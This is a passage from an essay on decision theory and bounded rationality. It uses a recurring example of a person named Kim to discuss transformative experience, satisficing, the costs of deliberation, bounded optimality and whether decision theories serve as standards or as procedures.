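The fourth premise matters most, since without it Kim could just pick a meaning. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson argues that it is reasonable to specify an end in a way that makes one's ends fit together better. If Kim is giving the party so that two groups of friends can get to know each other, she has a reason to favour conversation. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argues that people learn what matters to them partly by trying things and noticing how they turn out. He also thinks that people become able to weigh their ends against one another by deliberating, so an agent need not start with a common scale.

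A defender of maximising can reply that Kim has higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Perhaps she would rather be a host who cares about conversation. She can then choose the meaning of "a good party" that ranks highest by this preference, and maximise as usual. This works if the higher-order preference is definite. But she may want to be a generous host and not know whether generosity means giving people a lively evening or a relaxed one. She then has the same problem again, and moving up another level may not give her a definite preference either.

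She could instead treat the two meanings as possibilities and average over them. Suppose the expected utilities at a 0.3 chance of rain are these:

| Option | If a good party means dancing | If it means conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Porch | 68 | 66 | 67 |
| Indoors | 53 | 75 | 64 |

The porch has the highest average, though it isn't the best place for either kind of party. It would be a sensible compromise if Kim already wanted one kind and didn't know which. But if she hasn't yet decided which kind to want, there is no fact for her to be uncertain about, and once she decides, she will have a better option than the porch. Richardson and Millgram's argument therefore succeeds where people's ends really are unsettled, and an observer can't easily tell how often that is.

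### Choices that change what the chooser values

Kim can at least imagine both kinds of party. The philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in choices where imagination fails. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, defines a transformative experience as one that someone has to have in order to know what it is like, and that permanently changes what she cares about. Her fanciful example is becoming a vampire, and her main real one is having a first child. If Kim is deciding whether to have a child, the argument is:

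1. To maximise expected utility, Kim needs a utility for life as a parent and another for life without children.
2. If she decides by asking what each life would be like for her, the utility of being a parent depends on what it would be like.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. So she can't assign that utility when she has to choose.
5. Having a child would also change what she cares about, so even with an accurate forecast she would not know whether to use her present values or her later ones.

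Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, concludes that Kim's choice is not rational if she makes it by projecting what parenthood would be like for her, even if she decides against having a child. The argument doesn't apply if she decides on other grounds, such as whether she can afford a child.

Some philosophers reject the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's reply that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about being a parent. Paul answers that if this person already knows enough, parenthood would not be transformative for her. Paul's answer protects the premise but means it applies to fewer cases. The premise is more convincing for someone who might gain or lose a sense, such as a person born deaf who is considering surgery.

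A better reply is to accept the third premise and deny that the fourth follows. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need to know the value of an outcome if she has credences about what it might be. *Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* attributes this reply to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Suppose Kim values life without children at 60. From what she knows of other parents, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that being a parent would be worth 90 to her and a 0.4 chance that it would be worth 20. The expected utility of being a parent is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, which is more than 60, so she should have a child.

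It may be hard to know what credences to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sarah Moss, in which half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who isn't sure which group she belongs to can't simply use one half as her credence. If Kim's credence in the good result were 0.5 instead of 0.6, having a child would be worth 55 and she should not have one. But people often have to choose with poor evidence, so this difficulty gives Kim no special reason to abandon expected utility.

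Paul also objects that other people can tell Kim what parenthood was like for them, but not what it will be like for her. If she relies on their reports, she is no longer choosing her future by looking at it from her own point of view. I think this is a complaint about how she decides. It does not show that having a child fails to maximise her expected utility.

The fifth premise is harder to answer. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, treat it as a separate problem from the unknown value of the experience. Suppose Kim now values being a parent at 40 and being childless at 60, and knows that if she had a child she would come to value being a parent at 90. If she doesn't have one, her values will stay as they are. Pettigrew's proposal is to combine the values she has at different times in a weighted average. If her later values have weight *w*, the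 options score:

Have a child: 40(1 − w) + 90w = 40 + 50w

Remain childless: 60

She should have a child if *w* is above 0.4. She now has a quantity to maximise, but she still has to choose the weight.

The average also requires a common scale for the two sets of values. The arbitrary zero and unit of utility made no difference to Kim's choice of venue, but they matter when she averages her present and later values. If she halved all her later utilities as a parent, they would represent the same preferences, but having a child would score 40 + 5*w*, which is below 60 whatever the weight.

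So the criterion claim is incomplete in cases like this, because "maximise expected utility" doesn't specify which of the agent's values count, or by how much. Ullmann-Margalit went further in 2006 and argued that big decisions are not subject to rationality at all, because they tend to transform people. That seems too strong, since Kim can still rule out some choices. If both her present and her later self would prefer to have a child this year rather than next, she should not wait.

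### Committing to a reason

Ruth Chang's argument concerns choices like Kim's between law and the clarinet. Kim may know exactly what she values and what each career would be like. In Chang's view, she can still make one of them the right choice for her by committing herself to it:

1. Kim's reasons for law and for music are on a par, so they don't settle the choice.
2. She can nevertheless choose for a reason, unlike a shopper who takes one of several identical soup cans.
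3. She can do this by committing to something that one option offers, such as playing music every day, which then becomes a stronger reason for her.
4. After committing, she has most reason to study music, although she did not before.
5. She has therefore created the reason that settles her choice and has not discovered it.

Chang allows commitments to create reasons only when the agent's other reasons have run out. This avoids the worry that Kim could justify anything by committing to it. A commitment couldn't make it right for her to attend a terrible clarinet course, because her other reasons favour law over that.

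The main objection is to the third premise. If Kim has a reason to commit to music rather than law, she should have counted it at the start, and the two may not have been on a par. If she has no such reason, committing seems no different from picking arbitrarily. Chang can answer that committing, unlike picking, changes what it is reasonable to do afterwards. A shopper who has picked one can of soup would still swap it for an identical can and a penny. Before Kim committed to music, she could reasonably have accepted the law place with a $100 scholarship. After committing, she would be acting against her strongest reason if she accepted it.

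A defender of maximising might still say that Kim had a higher-order preference for being a musician and discovered it while deliberating. This could be true of some people who think they have made a commitment. The behaviour would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from Kim's choice whether she discovered a preference or made a commitment. Chang needs only some cases in which the higher-order preferences are unsettled too, and it would be surprising if there were none.

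### Is decision theory only about consistency?

Many decision theorists would say that these arguments don't count against decision theory, because it is only about how an agent's preferences should fit together. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post, distinguishes the rule for choosing as a requirement of rationality from the rule as advice, and takes Paul to be challenging the advice. *Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* similarly explains that Paul's problem arises only if utilities are more basic than preferences and people are supposed to deliberate with them. If utilities merely summarise Kim's preferences, she can't be missing a utility that she needs.

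This defends the representation claim well. Once Kim has committed to music and started turning down law schools, we can describe her as giving music a higher utility. The description doesn't explain, and isn't meant to explain, how she came to prefer music.

Consistency is much less helpful to someone who is still deciding. The student who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot was inconsistent, and he could have fixed this by changing either the choice or the price. Kim would be consistent if she wanted dancing and chose the garden, or if she wanted conversation and chose the living room.

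We can keep the criterion claim if we always relate it to a particular set of values. The garden is the rational choice given the values Kim wrote down before she remembered the baby next door, but the porch is rational given the values she would have given with the baby in mind. Someone who accepts the criterion claim still has to say which set matters, and the formula for expected utility can't settle this because it is the same for both.

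The procedure claim is harder to defend, because Kim can't calculate with values she hasn't formed. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, suggest that managers often do better to treat decision theory as a framework for a dialogue than as a tool that produces the answer. In such a dialogue, the result of a calculation can lead Kim to revise the values she put into it. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, so that the living room scores 57 and the porch 52. Kim is disappointed, and realises that she would enjoy a wet evening on the porch more than she had thought. She raises its value in the rain from 40 to 50, and the porch now wins with 59. The calculation helped her find out what she wants, but only because she was willing to reject its first result.

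## Can the effort of deciding itself be optimised?

Kim chose the porch only after doing one calculation, disliking the result and doing another. This took time she could have spent on the party, and none of the formulas so far accounts for that time. An agent who calculates before every choice may therefore end up worse off than one who follows a simple habit, even if all her calculations are correct.

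Thinking harder can also lead to worse choices. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon describes experiments in which people saw a random sequence of two symbols, 70 per cent of them X, and were rewarded for guessing the next one correctly. Someone who always guessed X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone looked for a pattern instead and guessed X about 70 per cent of the time, so they were right only about 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

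### Good enough

Simon proposed satisficing, a method of choosing that requires much less calculation. The agent first forms an aspiration level, a view about how good an option has to be. She then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Her aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

One example in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is a person selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Simon answers the objection that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000 by arguing that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. She may therefore never get to choose between those two prices.

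Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways. In each of two positions, he cut the lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move.

He distinguished two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is *substantively* rational if it is appropriate for achieving the agent's goals in her circumstances. It is *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If someone wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, then that diet is the substantively rational choice given the prices and contents of the available foods, however she finds it. Procedural rationality concerns how she looks for it, and whether she could find it with a reasonable amount of work.

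In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) pointed out that people who can't find the best option can instead find the best option in a simplified model of the world, or a satisfactory option in a more realistic model. He had used the first method to plan factory production. He and his colleagues assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which let them calculate the best production level from forecasts of average sales alone. They didn't believe that real costs followed this formula, but hoped that the best decision in the model would be a good one in the factory. Simon thought that neither method was better in general.

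### When a threshold is the best rule

A rule of taking the first good enough option can itself be the result of maximising. Suppose Kim is selling her house, and each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on her scale of utility. Waiting for each offer lowers her utility by 0.02, and she can't go back to an offer she has refused.

Let *r* be what she expects to end up with, after costs, if she keeps looking. She should accept any offer above *r* and refuse any offer below it. The next offer, *x*, is an improvement on *r* only if it is higher, and then the improvement is *x* − *r*. Averaged over all possible offers, the improvement is

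∫<sub>r</sub><sup>1</sup> (x − r) dx = (1 − r)²/2

Her prospects are the same after every refusal, so the average improvement has to equal the cost of one more look:

(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02

This gives 1 − *r* = 0.2, so *r* = 0.8. Kim should accept the first offer above 0.8. Other thresholds do worse:

| Accept the first offer above | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
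|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

Kim behaves like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, but to find this number she has to know the range of offers, how likely each one is, and how much waiting costs on the same scale. She also has to know that the offers are independent and that the market will not change. Simon derived a more general version of the rule for selling a house, and noted that the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers.

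His satisficer does without this information. She starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to offers. Suppose she begins with a threshold of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after each refusal. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she gets about 0.76 on average, slightly less than the 0.80 she could have got. But if the market is worse than Kim believed and no offer is above 0.8, a seller with a fixed threshold of 0.8 never sells the house. The satisficer still sells it and gets about 0.51 on average, compared with the 0.62 she could have got with full knowledge of the worse market.

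Simon accepted that we can describe a satisficer as an optimiser who takes the effort of thinking into account, and even that a well-adjusted aspiration level might match the optimum in the long run. But he thought this description missed the point of his theory, which was to explain how someone could choose sensibly without being able to do the optimiser's calculation.

### Deciding how to decide

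Suppose Kim insists on optimising anyway and wants to include the cost of her own thinking. She then faces a regress:

1. She has to choose a rule for selling the house. The best threshold is worth 0.80 to her, and the satisficer's rule is worth 0.76.
2. Working out the best threshold takes effort that costs her 0.05. This leaves her with 0.75, so she would do better to use the satisficer's rule without calculating.
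3. To discover this, she has to compare the two ways of deciding. But she can't know that the best threshold is worth 0.80 until she has solved the equation, and by then she has already spent the 0.05.
4. She could make a rough estimate instead. But some ways of estimating are better than others, and they have costs too, so choosing the best of them is a third decision.
5. The same problem arises at every level. If she has to find the best way of deciding before she makes any decision, she never sells the house. If she stops at some level, she hasn't optimised the way she decides at that level.

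In practice people do stop, so the question is what could make it rational to stop at a particular point. Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, treated the regress as a problem for the theory that agents optimise. Mongin returned to it in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, which considers the claim that an agent who optimises need not be rational. This is more provocative than the usual criticism of optimising, which is only that a rational agent need not optimise. Mongin thinks the costs of thinking are central to the claim. When Kim spends 0.05 on finding the best threshold, she optimises her selling rule but ends up worse off than if she hadn't.

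In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) defends optimising, at least as a way of modelling people with limited abilities. He continues the regress past every finite level and shows that it leads to a model of how the agent sees all her options, including every way of thinking further about them. Her options include accepting this offer, working out the threshold first, and considering whether to work out the threshold. The model covers every decision, so the agent must take the option that looks best to her. For Kim, this could be to stop thinking and use the satisficer's rule.

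Lipman's result shows that economists can consistently describe an agent with limited abilities as choosing the best option she perceives. But this doesn't help Kim decide whether to calculate. The satisficer's rule may look best to her only because she has badly misjudged what calculating would achieve. The result supports a version of the representation claim but leaves open how she should form her perceptions.

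Conlisk (1996) argues in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that deliberation is costly, and that good economics should count all costs. Economists can count this cost without adding another level of optimising. They can assume that at some early level people follow a rule of thumb or adapt to what has worked before. This ends the regress by giving up optimisation at that level. It also seems closest to how someone would really sell a house, but economists still have to find out which rules people use.

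### What a calculation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald faced a practical version of this problem in the late 1980s. A game-playing program has to decide which lines of play to examine before its time runs out. They treated each computation as an act with an expected value of its own:

value of a computation = expected utility of the act chosen after it − expected utility of the act that looks best now − cost of the time

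At a 0.3 chance of rain, Kim's garden scores 70, her porch 68 and her living room 53. Suppose she could spend five minutes thinking about how much she would enjoy the porch, and expects this to change its score to either 74 or 62, with equal probability. If it rises to 74, she will choose the porch, and if it falls to 62, she will choose the garden, which scores 70. On average she will get 72, 2 more than if she chose the garden now. She should think about the porch if five minutes of her time are worth less than 2.

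A computation can be worthless even when she would learn something from it. If five minutes' thought could raise or lower the living room's score by 10, the living room would still score at most 63, and she would still choose the garden.

Estimating the value of a computation takes time too. Russell and Wefald reduced this time by using quick estimates and treating each computation as if it were the last one before the program had to act. Treating each computation as the last can make the program stop too soon. Suppose Kim could do two calculations about the porch, and each is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 1.5. One rise would take the porch only to 69.5, which isn't enough to change her choice, so she would do neither calculation if she considered them one at a time. But there is a one in four chance that both would raise the score, taking it to 71, so doing both is worth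 0.25 before accounting for the time they take.

### Optimising the program instead of the act

Someone else could do the optimising before the agent starts. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that perfect rationality is an inadequate foundation for artificial intelligence because no real machine could meet its requirements. They propose a standard called bounded optimality. Roughly, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other that could run on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols, the designer looks for

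argmax<sub>l ∈ L(M)</sub> V(l, M, E)

*L*(*M*) is the set of programs that the machine *M* can run, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in environment *E*. The time a program takes needs no separate term, because a program that responds too late gets worse results.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a model of automated mail sorting, simplified here. A machine has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, which happens after two seconds half the time and after four seconds the other half. A quick method takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, and a slow method takes three seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the machine has no answer in time, it sorts the letter wrongly.

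| Program | Correct with 2 seconds | Correct with 4 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Slow method only | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Quick method, then the slow one if there is time | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Spend 1.5 seconds working out which method to use | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The third program is the best of the four. The last does worst, even if it always chooses the right method, because after 1.5 seconds of deliberation it is too late for the quick method on half the letters and too late for the slow method on the rest.

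The machine only has to follow the best program, which doesn't compare methods or calculate expected utilities because the designer has already done that. This ends the regress for the machine but not for the designer, who also has limited time. But the machine may sort millions of letters, so a slightly better design can justify a lot of work on her part.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents, but raises two difficulties. The first is that the best program depends on which problems we expect the agent to face, and it isn't obvious how to decide which to expect. For example, if every letter arrived three seconds before the next, the slow method would be right 95 per cent of the time and the third program only 80 per cent. The second is that finding the best program will usually be impossible in practice, even when we know which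 problems to expect.

### Biases as a good use of limited time

Psychologists now apply the same idea to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. A researcher first specifies the problem a person has to solve, the mental operations available and the effort each one takes. She then works out which use of those operations best balances results against effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she revises her assumptions about people's resources and tries again.

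This can make some apparent mistakes look reasonable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students seemed to price bets by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little. Suppose someone starts 16 points away from the right answer. Each adjustment halves the remaining error and takes 3 units of effort, and each point of error is as bad as 1 unit of effort.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if a point costs 1 | Total cost if a point costs 4 |
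|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 17 |

She should stop after two adjustments, although her answer is still 4 points too close to where she started. If accuracy mattered four times as much, she should make four adjustments. If this explanation is right, people will be less biased when accuracy matters more to them, and experiments can test this.

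However, a researcher who can choose the costs after seeing the results could explain almost any bias, much as we could describe any rule as maximising by giving its choices the highest scores. The explanation is informative only if she measures the costs separately or uses them to predict something new. Lieder and Griffiths also say we should not expect people's shortcuts to be perfectly resource-rational. The analysis can help researchers find hypotheses even if people often waste time.

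Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, emphasises that the theory serves both as a standard for assessing people and as a source of hypotheses about how their minds work. Evidence for it in one role is not automatically evidence for it in the other. If people turned out to make six adjustments where two would be best, the hypothesis would be wrong, but we could still say that they should have stopped sooner.

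### A standard of right action and a method of deciding

Moral philosophers had a similar debate about act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Critics object that people can't work out all the consequences of what they do, and would often do harm if they tried. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answers that such objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do.

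Suppose a lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble. If she stops to estimate the effects of a rescue on everyone concerned, the swimmer may drown. Act utilitarianism, as an account of what makes acts right, implies that she should dive in at once, because that has better consequences than stopping to calculate. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton with an indirect form of utilitarianism, on which people should decide in whatever way leads to the best results. That may mean following simple rules most of the time.

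The same distinction separates the criterion claim from the procedure claim. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, uses a version of it to deal with the regress and another puzzle. The puzzle is that it sometimes seems rational to deliberate in a way that leads to an irrational act. Suppose Kim sensibly decides that the party isn't worth more than a minute's thought, and so chooses the garden when the porch would have scored higher. One response is to weaken the standard, so that an act only has to be good enough. Another is to call her act rational because she deliberated rationally. Thorstad prefers to assess the deliberation and the act separately. On his view, Kim was right to stop thinking after a minute but still chose the wrong place.

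### Causal, evidential and updateless theories as standards

Philosophers have presented causal and evidential decision theory in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal decision theory as identifying the considerations that make a choice rational, which sounds like an account of what makes acts right, in Bales's sense. Eells introduced the two theories as paradigms for rational deliberation, which sounds more like a method.

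Causal decision theory works well as a standard for judging choices. If Kim takes both of Newcomb's boxes out of habit, her choice is right according to the theory, even if she has never heard of it. But the predictor may respond to how she decides as well as to how long she takes. A causal theorist who can adopt a habit before the prediction should therefore adopt the habit of taking one box, although it will later lead her to make what she considers the wrong choice. She can hold both views consistently, just as a utilitarian can endorse a good rule that occasionally leads to a bad act.

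The distinction also weakens the argument that the best theory is the one whose followers get the most. Greene judges decision theories by how well the agents who use them do, so his experiments test methods of deciding. A causal theorist could accept that people who use a different method get richer and still maintain that taking both boxes is the right act. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks the purpose of a decision theory is to be useful to the agents who follow it.

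Evidential decision theory also provides a standard, but its verdicts can depend on how the agent decides. Eells's defence of the theory in the smoking lesion case works only if the agent notices her craving before choosing. If she lights a cigarette without thinking, the act may still be evidence that she has the gene, and the theory may count it as a mistake. Two people with the same genes and tastes could therefore get different verdicts because one was more reflective.

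Updateless decision theory already separates choosing a policy from acting on it, much as bounded optimality separates the designer's work from the machine's. Someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging out of habit follows the best policy, and a predictor who knows of her habit will reward her for it. But as a standard, the theory can't do everything Dai's revised algorithm did. The two copies of Kim who must give different letters could each follow one of the best mappings and still win nothing, because the standard doesn't make them follow the same one.

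### Can a standard guide anyone who cannot apply it?

Calling a theory a standard makes it easy to defend, since we can then excuse every failure to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* suggests that people's limited abilities may pose the most serious challenge to theories of rationality and moral action. Knowing the standard may not help anyone decide if nobody can work out which act meets it. Simon similarly objected that prescribing a solution is pointless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of work.

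His example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route that visits a number of cities and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion routes, so he can't check them all. But he can easily tell which of two routes is shorter. He can start with a reasonable route, swap the order of some cities, and keep each change that shortens it. He uses the standard at every step, although he may never find the shortest route or know whether he has found it.

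A standard can also help people choose between methods. The owner of the mail sorter can read a thousand addresses herself and count how many each program gets right. She can do this without knowing what the best possible program would be, as long as she can find out the correct addresses for some letters.

This reply doesn't work if nobody can calculate the scores, even roughly. Dai's updateless agent can't compare two policies without the probabilities from *M*, and Dai did not say how to calculate them. In the counterfactual mugging, we can compare paying with refusing because the story specifies how the predictor will respond. But if Kim were dealing with people who understood her only slightly, and she had no idea how their behaviour depended on hers, she could not tell which of two policies scored higher. Updateless decision theory might still have a correct answer for her, but she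 would have to decide in some other way.
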